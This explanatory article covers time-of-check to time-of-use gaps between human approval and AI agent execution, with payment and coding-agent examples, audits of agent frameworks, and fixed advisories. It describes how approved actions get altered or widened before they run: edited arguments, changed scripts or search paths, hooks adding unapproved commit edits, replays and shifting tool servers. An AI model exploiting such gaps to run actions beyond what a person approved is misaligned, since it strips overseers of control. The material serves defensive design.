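# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps between human approval and agent execution

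## What a human approval covers and what can change before the action runs

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the time between checking something and acting on the result. If the thing changes in between, the action relies on a check that no longer applies. Operating-system researchers described the problem in the 1970s. It takes a new form with AI agents, because many of them ask a person for approval before they do anything serious. The approval is a check on the action as it stood when the person looked, but the action runs later.

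An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. To move money or delete a file, for example, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names an operation and its arguments (the values the operation needs), and the program carries it out. An approval step makes the program wait for a person, the approver, before it runs the action. An approval is the approver's recorded decision that a particular action may run. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of runtime approval. Some products now give the approver's job to a second language model, but the gap between approval and execution remains.

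### One payment from request to execution

Suppose a company's agent processes incoming invoices and asks to pay one of them, EUR 1,240.00 to a named supplier's account. The finance manager must approve the payment, and the company sends its payments out on Wednesdays.

| When | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent proposes | The model writes a tool call with the operation, the amount, the payee and the invoice number |
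| Monday 10:00 | The system displays | The manager's phone shows a request to pay EUR 1,240.00 to the supplier |
| Monday 10:20 | The person decides (time of check) | The manager reads the request and taps "Approve" |
| Monday 10:20 | The system records the decision | A database stores the manager's yes |
| Monday to Wednesday | The action waits | The payment sits in a queue |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The action executes (time of use) | The payment service transfers the money |

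The payload is the complete content of the action, including the operation, its target and all its arguments. The payment service is the execution point because it carries out the action and is the last place where the action can be blocked.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a study of coding agents, describes nearly the same sequence, in which the model proposes an action, the harness (the program around the model) checks it, a human approves it, and a tool executes it. Wang points out that this sequence relies on an assumption designers seldom write down, that the tool executes the same action the person approved. The sequence doesn't ensure this, so someone has to build in a comparison of the two actions.

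How much an approval covers depends largely on what the database stored at 10:20. If the entry records only that request 118 was approved, the approval covers whatever request 118 contains on Wednesday. If it also records the amount and the account number, a later step can check the request against them. Kodathala and colleagues found approvals in use that identify a run, a tool or a session but not the exact arguments.

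The time of check is also earlier than the tap, because the manager judged the text that the phone loaded at 10:00. If the amount changed at 10:10 and the screen did not update, the manager's tap at 10:20 approved an amount that was no longer in the request.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "time-of-check to time-of-use" dates back to at least 1976, when Abbott, Chin and colleagues used it in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* for a flaw they found in the large shared computers of the day. A user's program asked the operating system to read data into a certain area of memory. The operating system checked the address, queued the request because the device was busy, and fetched the address again when the device was free. In the meantime, the program could change the address, because it was stored in memory the program could write to. The operating system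 did not compare the address it had checked with the one it then used. An approved payment waiting for Wednesday is similar, because its details may change between the approval and the payment.

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the textbook case, which comes from Unix, in detail. A program runs with the administrator's rights but should write only to files that the ordinary user who started it may change. So it first calls `access` to test whether that user may write to a file, then calls `open` to open it. Both calls take a file name, and Unix looks up the name each time. If someone makes the name refer to a different file between the two calls, the program opens a file whose permissions it never tested.

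Bishop and Dilger say the flaw requires two conditions. The program must leave an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. They also explain that a program that uses the same file descriptor for both steps cannot end up at another file, because a descriptor is a handle that the system ties directly to the file.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes a product that checks the state of a resource before using it, although the state can change in between and invalidate the check. Most textbook examples involve links between files, but human approval of agent actions is another case of the same weakness. According to the entry, people seldom report cases that don't involve such links, but these cases probably exist in code meant to be secure.

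### What is different when a person does the checking

MITRE's most basic advice is not to check before the use or, where that is impossible, to shorten the interval between the two. Neither helps much with human approval, because a person has to decide before the action runs, and the system doesn't control how long that takes.

In the Unix case, the two calls are microseconds apart, and an attacker has to act between them. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents, examining pairs of tool calls in which the agent reads something and then acts as if it were still true. Such pairs appeared in 56 of 66 test tasks. In one test environment, fusing each pair into a single operation cut the average wait between the two calls from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. This fix cannot work when a manager reads a request two days before the bank transfer runs. *Runtime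 Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the facts behind a business approval can span days. Over that period, things change even if nobody is timing an attack.

The person also sees something different from what the machine runs. Unix checks the permissions of the file itself, whereas the manager reads a sentence on a phone. If the agent wrote that sentence, then, according to Kodathala and colleagues, the human approves a description rather than an action. Even an accurate sentence leaves things out. It may give the supplier's name where the payload holds an account number, and few managers know their suppliers' account numbers from memory.

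Human approval is harder to repeat than a program's permission test. A manager who has to confirm every payment twice will soon confirm without reading, so asking again right before execution is a poor general solution, although it is sometimes the right one.

Most research on agents has focused on other problems. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 execution-security papers by the mechanism they study and found two that deal mainly with time-of-check to time-of-use gaps.

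### Four ways the gap does harm

The tool call's arguments can change after approval. On Wednesday the agent resumes, rereads the invoice and rewrites the tool call, this time with EUR 1,420.00. The manager's approval is still in the database and the request number still matches, so the agent sends the wrong amount. Comparing the payload at execution with the approved one would have stopped the payment.

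That comparison must ignore every difference except a material change, one that alters what the approver agreed to. For example, "EUR 1,240.00" and "1240.00 EUR" are the same payment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design for browser agents that ignores spacing and capitalization in the payee's name and the formatting of amounts, so only a different payee or sum halts the action. Other systems convert both payloads to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing a payload as bytes, before comparing them.

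Suppose a manager approves a payment on Monday, and the payload identifies the recipient only as "supplier 4471". On Tuesday a colleague updates the bank details in that supplier's record. When the payment runs on Wednesday, the payload is identical to the one the manager approved, but the money goes to an account the manager never considered. The same flaw occurs in Unix when a program checks a file name and the name points to a different file by the time the program opens it. Comparing Monday's and Wednesday's payloads would not reveal the change, whether the new account is genuine or a fraudster's, because only the supplier record changed.

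Facts outside the payment can also change. The supplier may issue a credit note on Tuesday, so that the company now owes EUR 940.00. The account balance may no longer cover the sum, or the manager may move to another department and lose the right to approve payments. Bhadane and colleagues give an insurance example in which the approver is an agent that may approve claims under $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money is sent, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it but is now out of date.

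*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which only the approval changes. An agent prepares to install a new software version, and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check that it is still the right version passes, and the service installs it against the owner's wishes.

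The last kind of harm comes from using an approval too late or too often. The payment service transfers the EUR 1,240.00, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sends the request again. The supplier now has EUR 2,480.00 from one approval. Using an approval for a second execution that nobody approved is called a replay. A payment can also get stuck in a queue and go through when somebody clears it three months later, long after the company has settled the invoice by other means. In both cases, each transfer has the right amount and goes to the right account. The first could have been prevented by a record that the approval had already been used, and the second by a limit on how long the approval stayed valid. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) deals with the double payment by turning each approval into a right to one execution, which the system claims before the first step that has any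 effect.

### Why no attacker is necessary

A model that rewrites a call, a colleague who updates a record, a credit note and a lost confirmation are all ordinary events, and Wang's experiments deliberately leave out attackers. In one experiment, the approval covered one exact command for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to save the current changes to the project's history under the label "wip". The project contained a hook, a small script that runs automatically before each save, which added every changed file. The agent issued the approved command unaltered, and in 9 of 20 runs the save included an edit to a notes file that the approval did not cover. This shows that matching the approved command exactly is not enough. Because Wang planted the hook, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

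Stale checks can also cause large outages in systems with no agent or human approver. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the cloud provider lost the network addresses of one of its main database services in October 2025. Several copies of a program kept those addresses up to date. Before applying a new plan, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the service's main address, another copy had applied a newer plan. The slow copy relied on its outdated check and overwrote the newer plan with the old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan and every address with it. Customers in the affected region had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours, and other services were still recovering the following afternoon.

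An attacker makes the gap between approval and execution more dangerous by choosing what to change and when. But comparing the approved account number with the one about to be used catches a mismatch whether an attacker or a typing error caused it.

### The rule an execution point has to enforce

All four harms break the rule that an action may run only if it matches what the person approved and the approval still holds. An approval still holds if nobody has withdrawn or used it, it has not expired, and the facts it depended on have not changed.

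Both parts of the rule fail in practice. Santos-Grueiro reviewed seventeen security advisories for three agent products, all for flaws that the makers have since fixed. In five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have canceled it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the agent executed. These twelve were not timing problems, so a system with no delay between approval and execution could still run actions that nobody approved.

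The same approval must both still be in force and cover the action about to run. Suppose a manager approved paying an invoice to the supplier's old account, and separately approved paying it to the new account but then withdrew that second approval. If a system checks separately whether any approval for the invoice is still in force and whether any approval names the new account, both checks pass, even though the only approval naming the new account was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling.

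The test should run at the point of execution, because any earlier test leaves a new gap before the action runs. It also needs something better than a stored "yes" to test against, and three standard techniques provide most of what is needed.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and finding two different inputs with the same digest is practically impossible. A system can therefore store the digest of the approved payload and compare it with the digest of the payload about to run. Binding an approval means tying it to one payload so that it cannot authorize a different one.

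A digital signature is a value computed from a piece of data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. Kodathala and colleagues propose a design in which the approver's phone signs a value that commits to the payload's digest.

An access token is a string that a service issues to a program and accepts with later requests as proof of permission. Many tokens grant broad permission, such as starting payments from the company's account until midnight. An agent that holds such a token can pay any invoice, unless something else restricts it to the EUR 1,240.00 payment that the manager approved.

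## Changed arguments and what agent frameworks compare before executing

Many developers use a framework for the approval step instead of writing it themselves. A framework is a software library that calls the model, runs its tools and can pause for a person's decision. If the pending payment changes from EUR 1,240.00 to EUR 1,420.00 after the finance manager approves it, what the framework compares when it resumes largely determines whether the wrong amount is sent.

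### How a framework pauses and resumes

LangGraph, a framework made by the company LangChain, pauses for an approval in five steps:

1. The agent reaches a point where the developer has asked for a pause, with a payment ready to run.
2. LangGraph saves the agent's state, including the pending call, usually in a database. It also returns the request to the application, which shows it to the manager.
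3. LangGraph waits. According to LangChain, it will wait indefinitely.
4. The manager answers, and the application sends the answer back with a thread ID, which identifies the saved state to load.
5. LangGraph reloads that state and carries on, and the payment runs.

Other frameworks work similarly. In OpenAI's example for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the program writes the state to a file, reloads it, asks the person for approval and then resumes.

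LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made approval component in which the manager's yes is a message of type "approve" with no amount or payee. The amount and payee come from the saved state, so approving releases the payment with whatever values the state holds on Wednesday.

The state can change without anyone editing it. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line where it stopped, so any code before the pause runs again. Suppose that code reads the invoice and calculates the amount, and the supplier has sent a corrected invoice since Monday. The code now calculates EUR 1,420.00 and reaches the pause again. LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order within the step, so it applies the manager's approval of EUR 1,240.00 to the new amount and continues.

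### What the yes is attached to

Some frameworks tie approval to a run, which is one piece of agent work from start to finish. Agno, for example, can create an approval record in a database. Once someone resolves the record, the application continues the run without sending the decision again. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) found that Agno's server checked whether the run still had an approval pending. If none was pending, the server executed the arguments sent with the request to continue. It matched the call's identifier but did not compare the new arguments with the approved ones, which were still in the approval record.

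OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, uses an even broader yes. Santos-Grueiro found that after one confirmation it executes every action that is pending.

A framework can also match approvals to calls by their position in a list. If the model proposes several calls in one turn, LangChain by default presents them as a list and requires the answers in the same order. Suppose the agent asks to pay EUR 1,240.00 to one supplier and EUR 310.00 to another, in that order, and the manager approves only the larger payment. If the application sorted the requests from smallest to largest for display and returned the answers in that order, LangChain would execute the EUR 310.00 payment and reject the EUR 1,240.00 one.

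Attaching each answer to a call identifier prevents this mix-up, but the arguments can still change under the same identifier. Kumar tested a LangGraph server on which one user could edit a shared pending request and only another user could approve it. In all 12 versions that had the necessary feature, the server accepted an approval for the original call and executed the edited one, because it compared only the identifier, which had not changed.

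### The audit of ten runtimes

In October 2026 Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten agent runtimes, their term for frameworks and similar software that execute an agent's tool calls. They tested every runtime except OpenClaw with its own probe, a small test program, and used a stub in place of the language model so that the results would not depend on a real model's behavior. OpenClaw needs a real model to run, so they only read its released code.

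The evaluation also covered who could change a call's arguments after approval. A runtime failed if anyone able to call its documented function for resuming a run could change what it executed. To pass, it also had to withstand tampering by someone who could write to the database holding the saved state. Edits by the approver did not count as a fault, because the system is meant to allow them.

The results have twelve rows, including two each for CrewAI and AutoGen, which both have a general way to ask a person for input and a separate approval gate. The researchers could measure binding in eight of the twelve rows, of which three passed, one was partial and four failed.

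| Runtime and version | Arguments that run after the yes | Who can still change them | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Those in the saved call, if they match the approved ones | Nobody in the test | Pass |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | The exact code that the person approved | Nobody in the test | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Those the server kept | Nobody in the test | Pass |
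| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Those in the stored session | Anyone who can write to the session database | Partial |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Whatever the saved thread holds | Anyone who controls the thread | Fail |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Whatever the run holds when it continues | Anyone who can continue the run | Fail |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Those in the message history that the caller sends | Whoever sends the history | Fail |
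| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval hook | Those left after the last hook | A later hook | Fail, low severity |

Only the OpenAI toolkit passed by comparing the arguments of a reloaded call with the approved ones. It ties each call identifier to one canonical payload and refuses to run the call if the arguments differ. Santos-Grueiro also found that the toolkit looks up approvals by call identifier and a fingerprint of the arguments. Kumar tested this by saving a paused run, changing the arguments in the pending call and reloading it. The toolkit refused the changed call in all six trials, three on each of two versions, and executed the unchanged call in all six controls. So saving a run and resuming it later doesn't in itself make an approval unsafe.

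MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its Python toolkit passed because the arguments stay on the server that will use them, so whoever answers the request cannot change them. This guarantee is weaker than OpenAI's because nothing ties the person's answer to a particular payment.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the researchers sent, but it executed substituted arguments when they changed the stored session. In CrewAI, the gap comes from hooks, which are functions that the framework calls just before a tool runs. One hook can ask a person for approval, and a later hook can then change the approved arguments.

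Agno's failure has lasted through several releases. Kumar reproduced it in seven versions from 2.5.6 to 3.0.9, in five out of five attempts on each. Version 2.5.5 also executed the changed payment, but Kumar left it out of the count because it would have executed that payment without any approval. Kodathala and colleagues then ran their probe on three versions:

| Agno version | Changed arguments | Same approval used again for the same call |
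|---|---|---|
| 3.0.9 | Executed | Executed again |
| 3.0.10 | Executed | Executed again |
| 3.1.3 | Executed | Refused |

Version 3.1.3 thus stopped a simple replay but still did not compare arguments. Neither study identified a release that does.

How much a fail matters depends on who can resume a run. If only the company's payment server can, someone would have to break into that server to change an approved payment. But if the clerk who submits invoices can also resume the run, the clerk can change a payment after the manager has approved it.

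The audit tested the approval functions that come with each runtime. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a careful team can close several of the gaps, for instance by letting only a trusted service resume runs. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used coding agents. Kumar chose products to cover different mechanisms, not to represent the market. The LangGraph result occurs only if the access policy lets someone other than the approver edit the request. We can't tell from either study how common the fault is in deployed products.

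### What LangChain has changed since

LangChain has since added a mode that fixes the ordering problem. From version 1.4.6 of its Python library, each call can pause separately, and each answer includes the identifier of the pause it responds to. The JavaScript library has the same mode. As of late November 2026, the ordered list was still the default in both libraries, but LangChain recommended the new mode for new agents and planned to make it the default in the next major release.

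The new mode ensures that the person's approval reaches the right call and checks that their answer has a valid form. The documentation does not describe any comparison between the arguments the person saw and those about to run, so there is no good reason to assume that the new mode would pass the audit's test.

LangChain's component also lets developers write a rule that determines which calls need approval, and it applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs approval under the rule, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the person's answer, even if it was a rejection.

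Suppose the company exempts trusted suppliers from approval. The agent asks to pay a supplier who isn't on the list, and a colleague adds the supplier while the request is waiting. The manager then rejects the payment, but it goes out anyway. LangChain tells developers that the rule must give the same result for the same call, so the rule can't consult a list that can change. Another remedy would be to save the rule's first result with the pending call and use that.

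### Comparing the arguments or locking them

Kumar tested two fixes. A system can compare the arguments at execution with the approved ones, or it can stop unauthorized people from editing the pending call.

When the comparison finds a material change, the system refuses the call or asks the person again. The comparison has to come after every step that can alter the call, such as filling in default values or running hooks. In CrewAI, a comparison made before the last hook would miss that hook's change. Kumar added such a check to Agno, and it blocked the changed transfer and allowed the approved one.

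Kodathala and colleagues go further in their own design, a gateway between the agent and its tools that stores the call the person approved and executes that copy. If the agent sends different arguments with the approval, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs. In their simulated trials, changed arguments got through every time when the approval named only the run or session, and never when it was bound to the call. They regard this result as expected.

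Locking is simpler where it works. When Kumar used a LangGraph server access policy to deny the edit, the original call ran as approved. LangChain similarly advises companies that handle approvals in a separate system that a changed request should become a new job there, and that the answer to the old request should not be able to rewrite it.

A lock isn't enough when something has a legitimate reason to change the pending call, such as the retries and migrations Kumar mentions (a migration moves a system's saved data to a new format or place). A lock on edits also doesn't stop LangGraph code from recalculating the amount on resuming, or a CrewAI hook from changing it after the approval, because neither edits the saved request. Someone with direct access to the database can also bypass a policy that the server enforces. Comparing the arguments at execution with the approved ones would catch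 the changed amount in all of these cases.

But the comparison is only as trustworthy as the approved copy. In the test of OpenAI's toolkit, Kumar changed the pending call but not the approval record. Someone who could forge every trusted field in the saved state could make the two match again, and Kumar says the result does not cover that case. The approved copy therefore needs its own protection against changes. It is easier to protect than the pending call because nobody has a legitimate reason to change what the manager has already approved.

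Comparing is the better default for payments. A legitimate correction will sometimes require a second request to the manager, but that is a small inconvenience when a transfer is hard to reverse. A company can still add a lock where job roles allow it.

### When the approver makes the change

Sometimes the manager changes the arguments herself. She may know about a credit note that the agent missed, and correct the amount to EUR 940.00 before approving. LangChain supports this with an "edit" answer that contains the new arguments. In its default mode, the edit can also name a different tool, while the newer mode requires the tool to stay the same.

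An approver's edit and an unauthorized substitution can look the same to the framework, since both arrive as new arguments for a pending call. To tell them apart, the system has to verify that the arguments came from someone entitled to approve the payment. It must then store the edited version as the approved one, because comparing against the original EUR 1,240.00 would block the manager's correction. Santos-Grueiro added an execution check to LangChain that handled this properly and let the reviewer's edited call through.

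The system also needs to report the edit to the agent, because the model's record still contains the call for EUR 1,240.00. LangChain warns that after a large edit the model may re-evaluate and run the tool again. By default, the component therefore adds a note to the result, stating that a reviewer replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not repeat the original. The model may still repeat it, and the system should then treat the call as a new request, because the manager's approval covers only the EUR 940.00.

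## Approved names whose contents change

Comparing the arguments at execution with the approved ones doesn't detect a change in what the arguments refer to. In the payment to "supplier 4471", the payload on Wednesday still matched the approved one, but the supplier's record held a different account number. The system looks up what a name refers to only when it uses the name, which programmers call late binding. Because the lookup happens after the approval, the action can use contents that the approver never saw.

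For a payment, the fix is fairly simple: the system can look up the account before it asks the manager, put the account number itself in the payload, and pay that account. The problem is harder for coding agents because even a short command can depend on several names.

### A script edited after approval

Suppose the agent also maintains the company's invoice software and asks to run `sh deploy.sh`. The script `deploy.sh` is a file of commands that install a new version of the software, and `sh` is the program that runs it.

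1. At 14:00 a developer reads the script, sees that it installs the new version on a test server, and approves the command.
2. The system stores the approved command, `sh deploy.sh`.
3. At 14:10 a colleague edits the script so that it installs the new version on the live server, which sends real payments.
4. At 14:15 the system compares the command about to run with the stored one. They are identical, so the check passes.
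5. `sh` opens the script and runs the colleague's version.

The system did not compare the contents of `deploy.sh` at 14:00 with its contents at 14:15. If it had stored a digest of the file with the approval, it could have refused to run the edited script.

That digest covers only one of the names in the command. The computer looks for `sh` in a list of folders called the search path and runs the first match, so a program called `sh` in an earlier folder would run instead. It looks for `deploy.sh` in the current working folder, whose name may be a symbolic link to another folder. The script may also call other scripts.

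### Seventeen fixed advisories

Several of these lookups have caused security flaws in real products. The seventeen advisories that Santos-Grueiro reviewed concern Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands on a user's computers. Santos-Grueiro set the selection criteria before reading the advisories. Each advisory or public vulnerability record had to name a patched version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or rule allowed. The criteria excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro left out four more cases because their classification was disputable.

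In five of the seventeen, something changed between approval and execution:

| Product | What the person approved | What changed | What the fix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The script's contents | Checks the script against a snapshot from the time of approval |
| OpenClaw | A command | The search path, so a different program ran | Checks that the name still leads to the approved program |
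| OpenClaw | A working folder | The folder that a symbolic link led to | Refuses a working folder that is a symbolic link |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The operator's policy, which became stricter | Checks the current policy when it delivers the action |
| Cursor | A tool server's entry in a settings file | The command in that entry | Asks again when the entry changes |

Four of these are cases of late binding. In the queue case, the action stayed the same but the operator's policy no longer permitted it.

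In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the product ran. For example, some approval screens left out arguments that the product then used. In one OpenClaw case, a permanent approval of one exact command also allowed the same program to run with other arguments.

One of the twelve concerned a Claude Code plugin. The user had approved it at a particular commit, a fixed version identified by a hash, but Claude Code installed the newest version from a branch with the same name as that commit. A branch points to the latest version in one line of work, so its contents can change at any time. Claude Code now checks that the version it has fetched matches the approved hash.

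The makers classified four of the five changes as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, but none of the other twelve cases. The collection can't show how often approvals fail in practice, because thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw and products whose makers publish no advisories are missing.

### Side effects of an unchanged command

A command can also have unapproved effects when every file it depends on stays the same. In Wang's September 2026 experiment, a hook added an unapproved edit to the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%). In ten other runs, the agent tried to commit only particular files, and Claude Code blocked this more careful command because its text differed from the broader command that had been approved. In the remaining run, the agent didn't try to commit anything. Every commit that went through therefore contained the unapproved edit, so the 45% reflects how often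 the agent used the approved wording, not how reliably the hook worked.

Two similar tests produced unapproved effects in all 20 runs. In one, the project's settings made the approved test command, `npm run test`, read a file that the approval did not mention. The other used `cat`, which displays a file, but a different program with the same name came first in the search path, so it ran instead and changed a file.

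Wang then built an approval token, a code computed with a secret key from seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the approved scope and an expiry time. Replaying the recorded calls through a check of this token gave the following results:

| Unapproved effect | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
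| A session used an approval from an earlier one (simulated) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A hook added an edit to the commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The test command read an extra file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The token stopped one of the nine commits because the agent had added a second, harmless command after the approved one. In the other eight, every recorded field (agent, session, tool and command) matched the approval, so the check passed, and the hook then ran inside Git, the program that makes the commit. Comparing the hook at approval with the hook at execution would not have helped either, because Wang had installed it before giving the approval. Somebody would have had to examine the hook before approving the commit.

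Wang's paper is a single-author working draft about one product. During the runs, permission rules written in advance replaced a person's approval decisions. Wang also tried Codex CLI but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode, so there was nothing to compare.

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such side effects before approval. They sorted effects into six broad classes, such as writing files and using the network, and compared 111 approval records with what the commands then did. Forty records omitted at least one class of effect. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced that number to 17, and reading the project's settings and scripts reduced it to 13.

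In a separate test of 17 workflows, the researchers finalized their predictions before running anything. Adding those predictions to the approval records cut the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. Such predictions are useful for something like a package installation that unexpectedly contacts a server. They would have done little for Wang's commit, because every commit writes files, and a warning about file writes would not have shown the approver which edits the hook would add.

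### Hashing a script's contents

To protect a script with a digest, the system has to know which part of the command names the script. OpenClaw's developers needed several attempts to get this right. *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, describes a first fix on March 7, 2026 that covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later, the maintainers found that it missed scripts run with Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and released another fix on March 9. Within days, GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reported the same flaw with other script runners, and version 2026.3.11 fixed it.

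OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation describes file binding as "best-effort". OpenClaw ties the approval to the working folder, the exact arguments, the program's location where applicable, and one script file. If that script calls a second one, a digest of the first won't reveal a change to the second. A stricter system could refuse any command whose files it can't identify, but it would also block a lot of legitimate work.

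Hashing leaves a small gap of its own. If the system checks the digest of `deploy.sh` and then hands the file name to `sh`, someone can replace the file between the two steps. Opening the file once and using the same descriptor for both steps, as in Bishop and Dilger's Unix example, ensures that the system runs the same file it checked. However, anyone with write access can still edit the open file. It is safer to read the script once into a private copy, check its digest against the approved one, and run that copy.

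With hashing, even a legitimate edit cancels the approval. If the colleague had only corrected a comment in `deploy.sh`, the developer would still have had to approve the command again.

### Pinning plugins and branches

The code a branch name refers to can change, so developers can pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version they want. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin installs whatever is on the project's default branch at that moment. It advises plugin developers to direct users to a release with a tag, which is a label for one version, and to protect the tag so that nobody can move it.

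Red Hat also states that the plugin marketplace has no pinning by content hash. This is hard to reconcile with the advisory about a plugin pinned to a commit. Where commit pinning is available, it is stronger than pinning to a tag. Someone with enough access can move a tag to a different commit, but Git calculates a commit's hash from its contents and history, so different contents give a different hash.

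However, a pinned plugin doesn't receive security fixes until someone approves a newer version. Pinning also covers only what is in the repository. As Red Hat points out, a plugin can direct the agent to a remote tool server, whose operator can change what the server returns without making a commit.

Code review has the same problem, because a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another, can receive new commits after a reviewer approves it. GitHub and other code hosts offer a setting that dismisses existing approvals when new commits arrive, so the reviewer has to look again before the merge. Red Hat recommends a related rule that a branch must be up to date with the main one before it can merge, so that the review covers the code that will go in. On a busy project, these rules can require several reviews of a change that hardly differs from the approved one.

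### Tool servers that change

Before version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor asked a person to approve each MCP server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the name of the server's entry in a settings file, so the command in that entry could change without a new approval request. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the public record of the flaw, an attacker needed write access to a shared code repository or to files on the user's computer.

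Cursor now requires new approval whenever the entry changes, and Charikov and colleagues found that even an extra space triggers a request. This closes the gap between the approved entry and the one Cursor uses, but it doesn't distinguish a material change from a formatting change.

Real changes alone are common enough to cause many requests. In August 2026, Kraishan examined the public MCP registry, a directory of 21,643 tool servers (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026). Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, a description or destination had changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same. In 4.2%, the registered address had moved to a different host while the server kept its name.

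Most of these changes may well be harmless, since even a reworded description counts as a change. A move to another host is a better reason to ask for approval again. The registry doesn't record the definitions of the tools themselves, so a client has to save the approved definitions and compare them with the current ones to detect changes.

A tool's behavior can change even when its definition doesn't. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers and compared the responses with the original ones. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different responses in all ten repeats, although every server still reported its original version number. Some differences are normal, such as when a tool that reports current conditions gives a new answer because conditions have changed.

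In a separate test, *ProbeID* used servers that turned harmful after gaining trust. Checking the tools' behavior cut corrupted calls from 93 to 20 across 16 tasks. Such checks are useful for deciding when to re-examine a tool, but they can't replace a comparison of its contents when those are available.

### Restricting what a command can reach

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can use, so it can limit the damage without detecting what changed. If the developer approves `deploy.sh` with access only to the test server, the colleague's edited version can't install anything on the live server.

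It is hard to decide what access each command needs. A script meant to update the live server must be able to reach it, and the sandbox can't check whether the script is installing the right version. Sandboxing also wouldn't have prevented Wang's unapproved commit, because the extra edit was in the same project that the commit command had to read.

A sandbox can also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a since-fixed mistake in Claude Code's folder handling that let code run outside the sandbox. A sandbox also restricts only the programs that run inside it. Red Hat notes that Claude Code plugins run with all of the user's permissions, so a changed plugin can do anything on the computer that the user can.

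## Hashing the reviewed payload

With a digest, a payment service can check in one step whether the payment about to run matches the approved one. But hash functions work on bytes, and programs can write the same payment as bytes in many ways. Even one extra space gives a completely different digest, so the system has to put both copies into canonical form before hashing them.

### From the agent's request to the payment

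For the invoice of EUR 1,240.00, the procedure has eight steps:

1. On Monday the system fills in whatever the agent left open. It replaces "supplier 4471" with the account number from the supplier's record and adds default values such as the currency.
2. It builds a typed record, in which every field has a fixed name and type. The amount might be a whole number of cents, for example, and the account number a string of characters.
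3. It writes the record in canonical form.
4. It hashes the resulting bytes, usually with a function named SHA-256.
5. The manager reviews the payment and approves it, and the system stores the digest with the approval.
6. On Wednesday the payment service applies the same rules to the payload it has received and builds the record again.
7. It hashes this record and compares the two digests.
8. If they match, the service makes the payment. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent has to ask for a new approval.

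Because step 6 looks up the account again, a change to the supplier's bank details on Tuesday produces a different digest, and the service refuses to pay. If the digests match, the service has to pay the account in the record, because looking up the supplier again would open a new gap.

The comparison also has to cover every route to execution. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from an open-source website system's documentation, describes agent software that compared digests only in the code behind one approval screen. Another screen never received a digest to send back. The software also logged a warning when it failed to store an approval, then ran the action anyway. A check at the execution point would have covered both screens and could have refused any action without a stored approval.

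### Running the stored payload

The system can execute the approved copy of the payload, as the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues does, instead of checking one that the agent resubmits. The agent then needs to send only the approval's identifier.

When a service compares digests, one part of the program may read the payload to hash it, and another may read it again to make the payment. If the two parts interpret it differently, the wrong payment goes out even though the digests match. Running the stored copy avoids this problem. A service that compares digests should read the payload once, check the resulting record, and make the payment from that record.

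The digest is still useful when the system runs a stored copy, because a digest signed by the approver would reveal any edit to that copy.

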